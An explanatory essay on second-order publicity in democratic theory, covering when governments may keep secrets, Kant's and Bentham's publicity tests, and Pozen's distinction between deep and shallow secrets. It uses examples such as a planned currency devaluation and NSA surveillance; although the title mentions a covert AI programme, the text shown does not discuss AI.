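# Second-order publicity: when a democracy may keep secrets, and whether a covert AI programme could qualify

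## Why secret policies are a problem for democracy

Second-order publicity is an idea in democratic theory about when a government may keep secrets from its citizens. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson, who developed it partly with Amy Gutmann, argued that a secret policy can be democratic if officials publicly make and defend the decision to keep it secret. He was responding to a conflict between secrecy and democratic control that arises in every democracy. Elected governments employ spies, negotiate in private and plan military operations without telling voters. Voters cannot direct or judge what they don't know about, but some of these activities would fail if they were public.

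Most reasons for official secrecy are ordinary. In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, Chinen (2009) takes three from the philosopher Sissela Bok: officials need room to think a plan through before they announce it, some actions depend on surprise, and government files hold private information about innocent people. The British government gave the first reason when it refused to release the minutes of the March 2003 Cabinet meetings where ministers discussed military action in Iraq. The Attorney General argued that ministers must be able to challenge one another in private.

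### Secrecy, lying and privacy

A secret is something that one person or group intentionally conceals from another. A tariff schedule that nobody reads is obscure, but it is not secret unless someone is trying to keep people from reading it. An official who buries an awkward figure in ten thousand pages of released documents is also keeping a secret, and Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, points out that authorities can conceal information by disclosing too much.

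Lying goes further than concealment, so a good argument for keeping something secret is not enough to justify misleading people about it. A liar tries to make someone believe what the liar thinks is false, while a person with a secret need only withhold information. A navy can keep its submarines' locations secret by declining to discuss them, without publishing false positions. The distinction is less clear when officials give public reasons for a policy and withhold evidence against those reasons. Chinen discusses the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Bush administration argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Neither claim was true. Gutmann and Thompson commented that a false reason for war, and still more a deceptive one, casts doubt on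 the government's respect for its citizens as well as on the war. Chinen extends this concern to secrecy that hides anything that would undercut a stated reason.

Privacy is harder to separate from secrecy, since both can involve hiding things. Bok gives the example of a garden, which can be private without being hidden from anyone. A matter is private when other people have no legitimate concern with it. They have a duty not to pry, and nobody owes them an explanation. The legal scholar Alan Westin argued in 1967 that governments and parliaments have a right to this kind of privacy, as families and churches do, because any group needs some protection from outside pressure to reach its own decisions.

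Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, grants that a group may have privacy against outsiders, but argues that citizens are not outsiders to their government. She compares the government to a stockbroker who invests a client's savings. The broker uses her own expertise and forms her own strategy, so she acts autonomously in Westin's sense. But if her investments ruin the client, she cannot reply that what she did with the money was her private business. Her autonomy gives her no privacy against the client, because the money was the client's. A government is likewise answerable to its citizens, and if it could claim privacy against them, they would have a duty not to ask what it does.

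This does not mean that the broker or the government must reveal everything at once. Mokrosinska also imagines a woman who asks a friend to keep the plans for her birthday party from her. The friend then has a right to conceal the plans, and the woman has a duty not to look at them. People have a right to privacy before they deal with anyone, but a right to secrecy has to come from the relation between the person who conceals something and the person it is concealed from, for instance from the latter's consent. A government that wants to keep secrets from its citizens therefore has to show how it acquired that right.

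### Authorization, accountability and legitimacy

Mokrosinska borrows terms from theories of representation, calling the client a principal and the broker an agent. In a representative democracy, citizens are the principals and officials are their agents, which gives citizens two kinds of control over officials, authorization and accountability. Through authorization, citizens give officials the right to make a decision on their behalf. They do this mainly through elections, and also through laws that delegate particular powers. Accountability is the ability of citizens to demand an explanation from officials and to reward, punish or correct them.

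Both bear on legitimacy, which Chinen treats as the question of whether citizens have a moral obligation to obey or respect their government's laws and decisions. A legitimate government can be wrong about many things. For example, people who voted against a tax still have a reason to pay it, because they took part in the process that produced it and can try to reverse the result.

Secrecy weakens citizens' control over their government in two ways. Mokrosinska writes in a later essay for the Blog of the APA, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), that people cannot call officials to account without knowing what those officials are doing and why. People also lose their place as co-authors of the policies they live under. The philosopher Christopher Kutz has pressed this second objection hardest. He argues that citizens who do not know what their state is doing can neither consent nor object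 to it, and concludes that secrecy undermines the state's right to rule.

Whether a secret policy is justified and whether it is democratically authorized are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. A policy is justified if the moral and practical reasons for it are good enough. It is democratically authorized if citizens gave these officials the right to make this decision for them, and to make it in secret. A policy can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, if a broker moves your savings without permission into a fund that then doubles in value, the investment was good but you never authorized it. Likewise, signing the order for a foolish purchase yourself authorizes it but does not make it a good decision.

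A case from the Blog of the APA shows how the confusion arises in politics. The Polish government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons on Polish soil. Its leaders saw the alliance with the United States as protection against Russia, and thought the alliance required cooperation in the secret programme. If they were right about the danger and the remedy, that would help justify the prisons and the silence about them. It would not settle whether Poles had ever given their government the right to do such a thing without telling them. Officials who plead necessity tend to address only the question of justification.

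### A planned devaluation

Thompson, whom Chinen quotes, describes the underlying dilemma: with some policies, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". Westin lists currency devaluation among the things that governments need to conceal. It is a plainer example than military secrets, which also involve enemies and emergencies that make it hard to isolate the effects of secrecy.

Suppose a country fixes its currency at 4 crowns to the dollar, and the finance minister plans to change the rate to 5 on Monday morning. A trader who hears of this on Friday can buy 1,000 dollars from the central bank for 4,000 crowns and sell them on Monday for 5,000, a gain of 25 per cent at almost no risk. Every bank, importer and household with spare crowns has the same incentive. The central bank has to sell dollars at the old price until its reserves run low, and if the minister goes ahead, it will pay more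 to buy them back. By then the minister must either abandon the plan or carry it out in a panic, after the public has already paid for the speculators' profits.

Citizens have good reason to want a say in such a decision. Imported food and fuel will cost more, exporters will gain, and a family with a mortgage in dollars will owe a quarter more in crowns. The alternatives, such as higher interest rates or cuts in public spending, would each hurt different people. In any other field, people would argue about this at length in parliament and the newspapers, but here the argument would start the run on the currency.

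Even a refusal to answer can give the plan away. If the minister says "we have no plans to devalue" when that is true and "no comment" when it isn't, traders will infer that a devaluation is coming. The minister is then under pressure to lie, or at least to hide that there is a secret.

The secret at least ends by itself. On Monday everyone learns of the devaluation, and citizens can then question the minister and vote the government out, so accountability is delayed by only a few days. But they permanently lose the chance to approve or reject this particular devaluation beforehand. Other secrets, such as an intelligence programme, can last for decades with nothing to bring them into the open.

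### Bentham's actual publicity and Kant's hypothetical test

Philosophers were arguing about official secrecy well before modern intelligence agencies existed. In May 1789 a member of the House of Lords asked the British foreign minister about secret articles in treaties, and the minister refused to answer. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, discussed the incident in *The Principles of International Law*. He blamed the rules that allowed the refusal and argued that the Cabinet should keep no negotiation secret at any stage. Even if preliminary talks were kept secret, he argued, a concluded treaty never should be. He explained, "Over measures of which you have no knowledge, you can apply no controul."

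Bentham wanted officials' conduct to be made public to a real audience, which he called the Public Opinion Tribunal in his later constitutional writings. Tyler explains in *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* that the tribunal was a useful fiction, a name for anyone, citizen or foreigner, who took an interest in what officials did. Some would sit in on debates, others would write for newspapers or organize meetings, and electors could vote. The tribunal's only immediate power was publicity, so Bentham proposed a legal duty for officials to produce the information it needed.

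Bentham allowed exceptions to publicity. He favoured the secret ballot, because an open vote can expose the voter to pressure from someone whose interests conflict with the public's. He also accepted limits on disclosing the most sensitive evidence in criminal trials, and on free expression where national security was at stake. He insisted on careful, independent scrutiny of the security exception, so that officials could not use it to silence their critics. At least in diplomacy, he required those who want secrecy to describe a situation in which the lack of it would do some specific harm.

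The devaluation easily meets that burden because the harm from disclosing it is specific enough to calculate. The problem is procedural, since someone has to judge that this weekend's plan falls under the exception, and Bentham's tribunal of public opinion cannot do that without learning of the plan.

Immanuel Kant's approach seems to avoid the problem, because it needs no actual audience. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant held that an action affecting the rights of others is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. His examples include a large state that intends to annex a small neighbour that divides its territory. The large state could not announce its principle, because other small states would unite against it or rival powers would compete for the same territory. Kant took this as a sign that the principle is unjust. An official can apply the test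 privately, by asking whether he could openly avow his principle, and still keep the action itself secret.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) sets out several difficulties with this test. It is only negative, so a principle that passes may still be unjust. A state strong enough to ignore all resistance can announce almost anything without defeating its own purpose. The result also depends on how broadly one words the principle. Announcing that the police will raid a gang's warehouse on Tuesday would defeat the raid, even though the raid may be just, but the police can openly state the principle that they may keep the dates of raids secret. Likewise, the minister cannot announce the date of the devaluation in advance, but can publish a principle that exchange-rate changes may be prepared in secret when notice would defeat them.

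The legal philosopher David Luban suggested a revision, which the encyclopedia endorses. If publishing a principle would frustrate its purpose, that is a sign of injustice only if what frustrates it is at least partly something morally justifiable. This handles the examples rather well. Small states that band together against annexation are defending themselves against a wrong, while speculators who empty the central bank are not resisting anything.

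The official still applies the test himself. Kant's public is ideal and rational, so no actual citizen takes part. The official words the principle and then decides what an imaginary public would say about it. A finance minister who devalues the currency to rescue a friend with large debts in crowns will pass, just like one who devalues because the economy needs it, provided he describes his principle in the same general terms. The encyclopedia applies this to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held that secrecy may make right an action that would otherwise be wrong, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Even that doctrine may pass if its defender submits only the bland principle that any means are appropriate when they serve the utilitarian ideal.

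Officials then judge their own case, which is a problem even when they are honest. Britain's freedom of information law lets ministers veto disclosure in "exceptional circumstances". After ministers vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes, the Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, remarked that such disclosures would apparently always count as exceptional. The Blog of the APA cites the remark as a sign of how easily officials exaggerate the need for secrecy. Pitseys, who advised politicians during the Belgian constitutional negotiations of 2010 and 2011, makes a similar argument about closed-door talks. He accepts that publicity can make discussion worse, but favours it because the participants cannot be the ones to decide whether the benefits of secrecy justify it.

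Luban concluded that the best way to make sure officials adopt policies that *could* withstand publicity is to make it more likely that the policies *will* have to. The finance minister cannot follow this advice with Monday's devaluation plan. But parliament can debate, years before any devaluation, whether ministers should be able to prepare one in secret and what they must explain afterwards. Thompson built his argument on this kind of openness.

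## The argument for making the decision to keep secrets public

Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, complained that most writing on government secrecy neglected the democratic values at stake. Scholars studied the laws regulating secrecy, abuses by individual officials, or particular practices such as executive privilege, the American president's claim to withhold information from Congress and the courts. Most defenders of secrecy treated it as an exception that practical necessity forces on a democracy. In her essay on state privacy, Mokrosinska counts Thompson among the few who instead defended secrecy from democratic principles.

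### Dirty hands in a democracy

Thompson had approached the subject earlier, in *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987), through what philosophers call the problem of dirty hands. A leader sometimes has to do something wrong for the public good, such as ordering a military operation that will kill civilians. The political philosopher Michael Walzer had argued in 1973 that such a leader may do exactly the right thing in utilitarian terms and still be guilty of a moral wrong, and he asked how to discipline the leader.

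In *Political Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry that restates his earlier view, Thompson (2018) objects that this overlooks the citizens. A democratic leader acts in their name and with their implicit approval. If the decision has no democratic legitimacy, it is an abuse of power and there is no moral dilemma. If it is legitimate, citizens must ask how they can hold leaders accountable for decisions legitimately made in secret, and what they and the state owe the victims.

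He treats concealment as a special kind of official wrong because it prevents citizens from judging the others. A government that bombs a village secretly, for example, does not have to defend the bombing, as it would if it had acted openly. In judging deception, he weighs the importance of the goal, whether officials had other means, whom they deceive, and how far the deception spreads into other official business. He also considers the deceivers' accountability, meaning whether the deception could be approved in advance or discovered later.

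If citizens discover a secret policy only after it has been carried out, they are too late to stop it, and it seems they cannot approve it in advance if they must not know what they are approving. The 1999 essay is an attempt to show how they could still give some approval in advance.

### The steps of the argument

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, and Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, both discuss the essay closely. Spelled out, the argument that emerges from their accounts has six steps:

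1. Democratic officials need citizens' authorization for what they do, and must be accountable to them for it.
2. Citizens cannot authorize, or hold officials to account for, something they know nothing about.
3. Some policies that citizens would endorse work less well, or not at all, if officials disclose them.
4. Officials who decide to conceal such a policy are also acting on citizens' behalf, so they need authorization for that decision and must answer for it.
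5. Citizens can often debate the decision to conceal without learning what officials are concealing.
6. Secrecy is therefore acceptable in a democracy only if officials make and defend the decision to conceal in public.

The first three steps produce the dilemma that the finance minister faced over the devaluation. Thompson's solution is to separate the policy from the decision to hide it. Officials may be excused from publishing a policy that depends on surprise, but they must still defend their use of secrecy if they can do so without giving the surprise away.

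The fifth step includes the word "often" because a debate about whether to keep a secret would sometimes reveal it. A government that has broken an enemy's cipher cannot ask parliament whether to keep this secret, because the enemy would then change the cipher. But it can ask whether its codebreakers may keep their successes secret in general. If officials cannot find a description that is safe to publish and still tells citizens what they are being asked to accept, the argument does not justify going ahead.

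Even when the debate takes place, citizens approve only a kind of secret, which may not amount to approving the policy. Suppose the client in Mokrosinska's essay on privacy signs an instruction that lets her broker buy up to 10,000 dollars' worth of shares in any company without telling her first, because word of a purchase might drive up the price. She has chosen this way of buying shares, though not the shares themselves. Her permission is real, but it covers only what the instruction describes, so it does not let the broker buy anything other than shares.

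Pozen makes a similar argument about voters. If the public has voted for a system in which certain officials may keep certain types of secrets, officials who keep those secrets are carrying out the public's instructions. He regards this as a victory for democracy and more than a concession to necessity, provided the officials use their authority faithfully and someone reviews what they did. He thinks the argument is most persuasive when the secret is general and officials sincerely and reasonably believe that the public would want them to protect it.

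The American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed shows what citizens lose when officials skip public debate. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, points out that the National Security Agency's programme relied on assumptions about which reasonable people disagree, including how great the risk to public security was and how much privacy to give up to reduce it. Citizens could have debated both questions without learning any target's name. The philosopher Eric Boot concludes that the agency's decision lacked democratic legitimacy because it settled these questions alone.

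### The comparison with Heisenberg

Thompson compares the officials' predicament to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of a particle. Heisenberg illustrated the principle with an imaginary microscope. To see an electron, you have to bounce light off it, and the light knocks the electron off course. Thompson's comparison relies on this illustration, in which looking at a thing disturbs it.

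To find out whether citizens approve of a secret policy, officials would have to tell them about it. As Pozen explains, disclosure would risk the advantage that officials think the public wants them to preserve. Officials can therefore never be completely sure that a secret decision would survive publicity. They have to guess, and because the policy is their own, they have an interest in guessing that citizens would approve.

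The comparison holds for a particular policy but usually not for the rule under which officials conceal it. A parliament can debate for months whether to let the police tap telephones with a judge's warrant, and no suspect will learn from this whether his own phone is tapped. Legislators can find out what people think of wiretapping without disrupting any investigation.

### What officials must make public

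Second-order publicity requires officials to disclose the existence of a secret, their reasons for it in general terms, and the process they used to approve it. Pozen proposes that the US Congress put this into law by requiring the executive to publish the types of activities it has undertaken, its reasons, and the processes and legal authorities it relied on, while letting it withhold the specific content.

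The reasons for secrecy can be general, but they have to be specific enough for someone to disagree with. An economist can dispute the claim that advance notice would start a run on the currency, for example. "National security" alone is hardly specific enough, because it fits almost any secret. The process matters too, because citizens need to know whom to hold responsible. They should be able to find out which official approved the secrecy, under what law, and whether anyone else could have refused.

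Unmarked police cars are an easy case. Suppose a city has 200 patrol cars, and the police chief wants to remove the markings from 20 of them because drivers slow down for a marked car and speed up once it has gone. The city council publishes the proposal, holds a hearing and votes for it. The rule limits the unmarked cars to traffic enforcement and requires the chief to report each year how many drivers those cars stopped in each district. Nobody publishes where the cars will be on a given morning.

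Drivers now know that the city uses unmarked cars, why it does so and who approved it, but not whether the grey saloon behind them is one. Publishing the cars' positions would defeat the purpose, while announcing the policy doesn't hinder the police and may even help them, since drivers know that any grey saloon might be a patrol car. Residents can object at the hearing that a criminal might pose as an officer in an unmarked car, or that the police might send most of the cars to poor neighbourhoods. The council can respond by requiring uniforms or changing the reporting rules without revealing any car's position.

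The council's vote allowed secrecy only about the positions of cars enforcing traffic law. If the chief later uses the 20 cars to follow the mayor's political opponents, he cannot appeal to that vote and would have to publicly defend using the cars for that purpose.

Undercover policing is a harder case. Mokrosinska notes that the police could not infiltrate criminal networks if they revealed in advance where they would place agents and how to recognize them. The secret may also last for years, whereas a speeding driver learns about the unmarked car as soon as its lights come on. But a legislature can still debate whether officers may commit crimes to protect their cover, which groups they may infiltrate and who has to approve an operation. Criminals who follow the debate will learn that they might meet an undercover officer, but they probably suspected that already.

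### Gutmann and Thompson on publicity

Thompson had worked out much of this with the political theorist Amy Gutmann in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), a defence of deliberative democracy, the view that citizens and officials should justify laws to one another with reasons. In the third chapter, on publicity, Gutmann and Thompson explain Kant's principle and, according to Pozen, defend it on moral and deliberative grounds. They also think secrecy weakens citizens' ability to deliberate and consent, especially when citizens do not know there is a secret to ask about.

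Gutmann and Thompson direct one of their arguments at utilitarians, who would decide whether to conceal a policy by comparing the results of secrecy and openness. They reply that this neglects what publicity contributes to the policy's desirability. Suppose, to take Pozen's example, that a public health agency withholds evidence about a virus to prevent a panic. Its scientists may be the best judges of how early or late disclosure would affect people's health, but they have no special expertise in weighing those effects against the value of letting people see some of the evidence and choose their own precautions. People work out what they want from a policy partly by arguing about it, so the agency cannot assume it already knows the public's goals.

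The chapter also distinguishes particular secrets from general ones. In Pozen's description, particular secrets concern things like identifiable sources and targets, while general secrets concern higher-level plans and goals. A legislature can permit particular secrets and forbid general ones.

The Bush administration's treatment of terrorism suspects involved both kinds of secret. The administration refused to disclose its decision that the Geneva Conventions did not prevent the CIA from holding unacknowledged detainees at secret sites around the world. That decision was a general secret, since it affected anyone the agency might hold this way. The name of an informer who helped the CIA find one of these detainees would be a particular secret, and publishing it could get the informer killed. Americans could have debated the decision without knowing any informer's name. They first read about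 the sites in the *Washington Post* in late 2005, perhaps four years after the CIA set them up.

Pozen admits that in some cases it may be quite difficult to draw a principled line between particular secrets and general policies. Kant's test had the same weakness, because officials could choose how broadly to word their principles. In the devaluation example, "5 crowns to the dollar on Monday" is clearly a particular secret, and the country's policy on fixed exchange rates is clearly general. "The minister expects to devalue this year" is somewhere between them. Citizens could have a useful debate about it, but publishing it would also start the run on the currency. Officials therefore keep a good deal of discretion over intermediate cases like this one.

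Gutmann and Thompson also accept some secrecy because it improves deliberation. Behind closed doors, officials can try out an idea, concede a point or change their minds without worrying about how it will look. Mokrosinska cites them alongside the political theorist Jon Elster, who compared the closed American constitutional convention of 1787 with the open French constituent assembly of 1789. She also cites research on the European Council of Ministers and the Swiss parliament. She reports that these studies support the view that an audience makes deadlock more likely and lowers the quality of debate.

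Some legal systems protect such discussions. American law exempts certain internal deliberations from disclosure before officials reach a decision, and in 1984 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognized a protected sphere in which the government can deliberate without parliamentary interference.

This kind of secrecy usually satisfies second-order publicity easily. People know that cabinets meet in private and why, and the decision normally becomes public once ministers have made it. Pitseys objected that the people in the room should not decide whether the benefits justify meeting in private. Second-order publicity partly answers this objection, because outsiders can debate the rule that makes the meetings private. But the evidence that privacy improves debate supports only private discussion of a public law, not a law or programme that stays hidden after the discussion ends.

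### Necessity and time limits

Thompson also requires secrecy to be necessary, meaning that concealment must help the policy work. Mokrosinska quotes his remark that some democratic policies, if made public, "could not be carried out as effectively or at all". This requirement is separate from second-order publicity, which concerns who decided to conceal the policy and whether they defended that decision openly. A parliament that voted after a public debate to conceal the price of school lunches would satisfy the publicity requirement, but the secrecy would still be unjustified because publishing the price would not make the lunches any worse. Officials who are right that a programme needs secrecy, but never tell anyone that they have given themselves permission to keep it secret, meet the necessity requirement but not the publicity requirement.

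Officials who justify secrecy by necessity alone can apply that justification to many areas of policy. Mokrosinska describes how governments have extended the language of national security to migration, energy, climate change, public health and finance. A 1989 British law tasked the domestic security service with safeguarding the nation's economic well-being. In Europe, officials allowed for secrecy in the enforcement of migration policy by calling immigration a threat to national security.

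A defender of necessity might propose that citizens keep their right to hold officials to account until a danger passes some threshold of gravity, after which security takes priority. Philosophers call this position threshold deontology. Writing for the Blog of the APA, Mokrosinska argues that the threshold will not stay fixed. Suppose a government has agreed to suspend accountability only in case of invasion, and then an unforeseen danger appears. Officials must decide whether it qualifies, and they may conclude that they have to lower the threshold to deal with it. The next unforeseen danger gives them a reason to lower it again. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet makes the same argument about emergency laws. However carefully a legislature lists the emergencies that justify suspending the law, a government can claim that a new emergency justifies setting the list aside.

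Mokrosinska concludes that necessity cannot give officials the authority to keep secrets. She thinks it can lead at most to what the philosopher David Owen calls vindication, which does not make an official's act justified. A community may look back on the act and judge that it was wrong, yet have no reason to regret it.

Second-order publicity deals with part of this problem, because legislators and voters help set the threshold and can see when officials try to move it. But someone still has to apply the public rule. If a law allows secrecy "when notice would defeat the policy", ministers will normally decide whether a particular policy meets that test, and they can exaggerate here too.

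Thompson also considers ways of limiting a secret, such as making it temporary or disclosing part of it. In her 2018 account of the essay, Mokrosinska finds only two conditions in his test, necessity and second-order publicity. On that reading, a time limit is an additional safeguard, not a requirement. Pozen requires a later review in his own argument about voters, but he does not attribute that requirement to Thompson.

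A secret can have an end date and still fail Thompson's test. Suppose an agency closes a file for thirty years under a rule that nobody outside the agency has heard of. Historians will eventually read the file, but nobody ever publicly defended the decision to close it. A permanent secret could pass if a parliament approved it after an open debate. The parliament might decide, for example, that the police should never reveal the names of informers, even after their deaths, because otherwise people would not risk informing on gangs that could take revenge on their children. Opponents could use the debate to argue for a limit of a hundred years.

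### Whether the same values support openness and secrecy

Thompson writes that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on "the very same democratic values ...", which is a stronger claim than that a democracy may tolerate secrecy on certain conditions. Mokrosinska says it is not obvious from the essay which values he means. He appeals to accountability when he argues for openness, but in his argument for secrecy she finds only the appeal to necessity and the requirement of second-order publicity, and neither is the same reason as accountability.

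Her objection seems correct but limited. Necessity explains why a policy needs secrecy to work, which could be just as true in a dictatorship. Second-order publicity is a democratic requirement, but it restricts secrecy without giving anyone a reason to want it.

She suggests, as a possible repair, that the shared value might be government by consent. Thompson remarks that the policies that publicity would undermine may well be ones to which citizens "would consent if they had the opportunity". Citizens who would agree to a policy have reason to accept the secrecy it needs, and they can also demand an explanation from officials, who govern by their consent. But this consent is as hypothetical as the approval in Kant's test, and people have not authorized a policy just because they would have accepted it. Second-order publicity adds some actual consent, though only to the general practice.

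Secrecy that improves deliberation fits Thompson's claim better. People who value good public reasoning want officials to explain their decisions openly, and for the same reason they may want those officials to test their ideas in private first. That value does not obviously justify secrecy about a devaluation or an undercover operation, where secrecy is meant to surprise someone.

In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation that Thompson supervised, Bruno (2017) looks for a wider foundation, arguing that representation, liberty and equality create duties of transparency but also permit concealment in some contexts, including deliberation and dissent. To remain free, for example, people need to know what their government is doing, but those who oppose it may also need to meet without its knowledge. However, this example concerns citizens keeping secrets from the state, so it does not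 by itself show that the state may keep secrets from citizens.

Mokrosinska offers her own defence of Thompson's claim, starting from the right to know. If people have a human right to the information they need to make autonomous choices, and in a modern society this includes some information that the government holds, they will still disagree about which information that is. One person thinks she needs to know about electronic surveillance, another wants the minutes of ministers' meetings with their advisers, and a third wants politicians' tax records. Someone has to settle the matter, and Mokrosinska follows theorists who assign this task to democratic legislation. When a legislature passes a freedom of information law, it specifies what citizens are entitled to see, and so also what the government may withhold. The right to know and the permission to keep secrets therefore come from the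 same decision, made for the same reasons.

Mokrosinska finds support in a 2013 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Serbia's intelligence agency had refused to give a Belgrade organization information it requested, even after the country's information commissioner ordered the agency to release it. The court held that the agency's "obstinate reluctance" to obey the order violated the organization's freedom to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. She infers that the court let Serbia's own information law determine what the human right covered.

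This gives openness and secrecy a common source, but it does not settle where a legislature should draw the line between them. A law that exempted almost every government document would come from the same kind of decision as one that exempted few. Citizens who think an exemption is too broad need to know what types of information it covers and why officials want the exemption. Second-order publicity would oblige officials to tell them.

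## How much about a secret must be public

Officials can admit to a secret without telling citizens much. A minister who says only that the government keeps some matters confidential tells them nothing new, because every government does. But a more detailed admission may ruin the plan, for example if officials say that the police will arrest the leaders of a particular gang this week. To work out what an adequate admission would contain, political theorists have borrowed a distinction between deep and shallow secrets from the study of private law.

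### Deep and shallow secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction between shallow and deep secrets in *Legal Secrets* (1988), a book on the common law. In Pozen's example, a boss holds a closed meeting to discuss an employee's performance. What happened in the meeting is a shallow secret if the employee knows the meeting took place, and a deep secret if she has no idea there was one.

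Only an employee who knows about the meeting can ask her boss about it, try a colleague who was there, or decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust, and that the law should make people disclose them unless there are compelling reasons against it. She also implied that they more often involve bad faith, since someone who hides even the existence of a secret may well be embarrassed by its content. Some deep secrets are innocent, such as a surprise birthday party. But the woman in Mokrosinska's essay who asked a friend to hide her party plans knew that there were plans, so that secret was shallow.

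Scheppele wrote about disputes between private parties, and Gutmann and Thompson applied her distinction to governments in *Democracy and Disagreement*. They call a secret shallow if citizens know that officials are withholding a piece of information, and deep if citizens don't even know that. Citizens can challenge officials who keep a shallow secret and demand that they reveal it. With a deep secret, citizens are "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers".

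Pozen thinks this is too simple for governments. Someone may vaguely suspect that officials are hiding something, which is neither knowledge nor complete ignorance. Officials also know different things, so the same programme may be a shallow secret to a few senators and a deep one to everybody else. He therefore treats depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know that there is a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out.

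### The depth of an assassination plot

Pozen's main example is an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader, whom he calls Prime Minister X. At first the plot is about as deep as a government secret can be, because only the agency and a few White House officials know about it and nobody else has any reason to suspect it.

As more people learn that something is going on, the secret becomes shallower and less likely to last. Each new person might talk, and the extra meetings and messages give outsiders more to notice.

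It also matters who these people are. CIA officers have similar training, work for the same agency and are used to keeping quiet. If the agency tells several Justice Department lawyers that it is planning to assassinate a foreign leader, they will probably object, because their main job is to enforce the law and American law forbids such assassinations. If they can't stop the plot, they may take their objections to other officials. By this measure, telling three lawyers could reduce the depth of the secret more than telling thirty more CIA officers would.

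People who know that a secret exists may know only that the CIA is planning something abroad, or they may know everything except the date. Pozen also counts what they know about the procedure for making something secret. The United States publishes its rules for classifying documents, so citizens know how an official makes a document secret even if they never see the document. But these rules give them little warning of secrets they would never have expected. Americans assume that their government uses undercover agents against terrorists and conceals the agents' names. They would not infer from the classification rules that the CIA is planning to kill a prime minister, especially when they believe the law forbids it.

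Even if the CIA announced the plot the day after the killing, Pozen would still call it a deep secret, because nobody outside could have influenced the decision. By that measure, the finance minister's announcement on Monday also comes too late. So if the devaluation is a shallow secret, it is because voters already knew that ministers prepare such changes without warning. The CIA would be unlikely to announce the plot. Under its doctrine of plausible deniability, it planned covert operations so that the United States could credibly deny its role if someone discovered them.

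Pozen combines the four measures to define deep and shallow secrets. A government secret is deep if a small group of similar officials conceals its existence from the public and from other officials, so that nobody else can learn about, check or influence what the group does. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something relevant and can make some estimate of what it is. A programme that the executive reveals to the other branches of government but not to the public falls in between.

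The four measures can conflict, and Pozen offers no formula for weighing them. If ten thousand soldiers under one command know of a secret weapon, and three people, including an opposition politician, know of a secret court ruling, it isn't obvious which secret is deeper. The measures are more useful for comparing two ways of keeping the same secret, since it is usually clear whether telling another group, or telling them sooner, would make it shallower.

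### How detailed a description citizens need

The depth of a secret also depends on how one describes it, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. Hardly any secret is deep if the description is vague enough. Everyone knows, for example, that the American president is trying to defeat terrorists, so in a sense no method he uses is a complete surprise.

Gutmann and Thompson class the American government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War as a deep secret. Pozen asks what justifies this, given that Congress had publicly declared war and everyone expected the military to develop secret methods of fighting it. He answers that the experiments were so new and shocking that knowing about the war gave people no effective notice of them. People could more easily anticipate that the air force would secretly choose which German cities to bomb.

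The Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program shows how much can depend on the level of detail. Here are five true descriptions of it, from the vaguest to the most exact:

1. The government is trying to find terrorists.
2. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications in order to find them.
3. The NSA intercepts some Americans' communications without the court orders that a 1978 law requires.
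4. It does this with the help of particular telephone companies and chooses the calls by a particular method.
5. It is listening to calls on a particular number.

Hardly anyone would object to the first description. A few people might object to the second because they oppose all interception, but most would assume that the agency was obeying the law, so they would not be approving what it was really doing. The third includes the feature people would argue about. Some would say that the president has to obey the law like anyone else, and others that the courts are too slow and Congress should change the law. Terrorists would learn little from this argument, because they already knew that the NSA could tap their telephones with a court order. The fourth would help customers who wanted to complain to their telephone company, but it would also help a terrorist choose a different one. Publishing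 the fifth would end the interception.

A third-level description would therefore have let citizens consent or object to the programme, but the administration concealed the programme at that level. More generally, a description must include whatever a reasonable citizen would be most likely to object to, without helping the people the policy targets. A description of the surveillance programme could have met both requirements.

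The assassination plot may leave no room between what the public must know to judge it and what can be disclosed without defeating it. To consent or object, Americans would need to know at least that the CIA may kill foreign leaders, and that alone would make Prime Minister X's bodyguards more careful. Pozen accepts that for the CIA's purposes shallowness, meaning that the public knows a secret is being kept, "would only get in the way". If there is no such room, second-order publicity can't justify the plot.

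### Whether citizens can consent to deep secrets

Pozen divides consent to secrecy into three stages. At Time One, citizens decide in public what kinds of secrets officials may keep. At Time Two, officials keep those secrets, and citizens may not know whether they approve of what officials are doing. At Time Three, citizens find out what officials did and judge it. For the devaluation, Time One is the parliamentary debate about whether ministers may prepare exchange-rate changes in secret, Time Two is the weekend before the change, and Time Three is Monday. It is a little odd for people who govern themselves to be bound at Time Two by what they decided at Time One, but Pozen thinks the same oddity arises whenever a democracy legally limits its own later choices.

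Suppose parliament instead passes a law that lets ministers do whatever they think the economy needs and never tell anyone. Voters would have no idea what they were agreeing to at Time One, and there would be no Time Three. Pozen denies that this is delegation, calling it "an abdication of collective agency" and comparing it to a vote to give up the right to vote. He also doubts that such a statute would have clear enough limits to count as law.

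Officials can't fix this by appealing to what the public would have wanted. Pozen is fairly sympathetic to such appeals when a secret is shallow. But an official who keeps a deep secret has much weaker evidence of what people would approve, and she could only get better evidence by telling more of them, which would make the secret less deep.

A defender of deep secrecy could reply that people sometimes choose ignorance for good reasons. A politician may put her shares into a blind trust so that she won't know which companies her decisions would enrich, and nobody thinks she has given up her agency by doing so. If an individual can do this, perhaps a people can decide, after a full debate, that its intelligence service should do certain things and never report them. Forbidding a majority to make that choice might even seem paternalistic.

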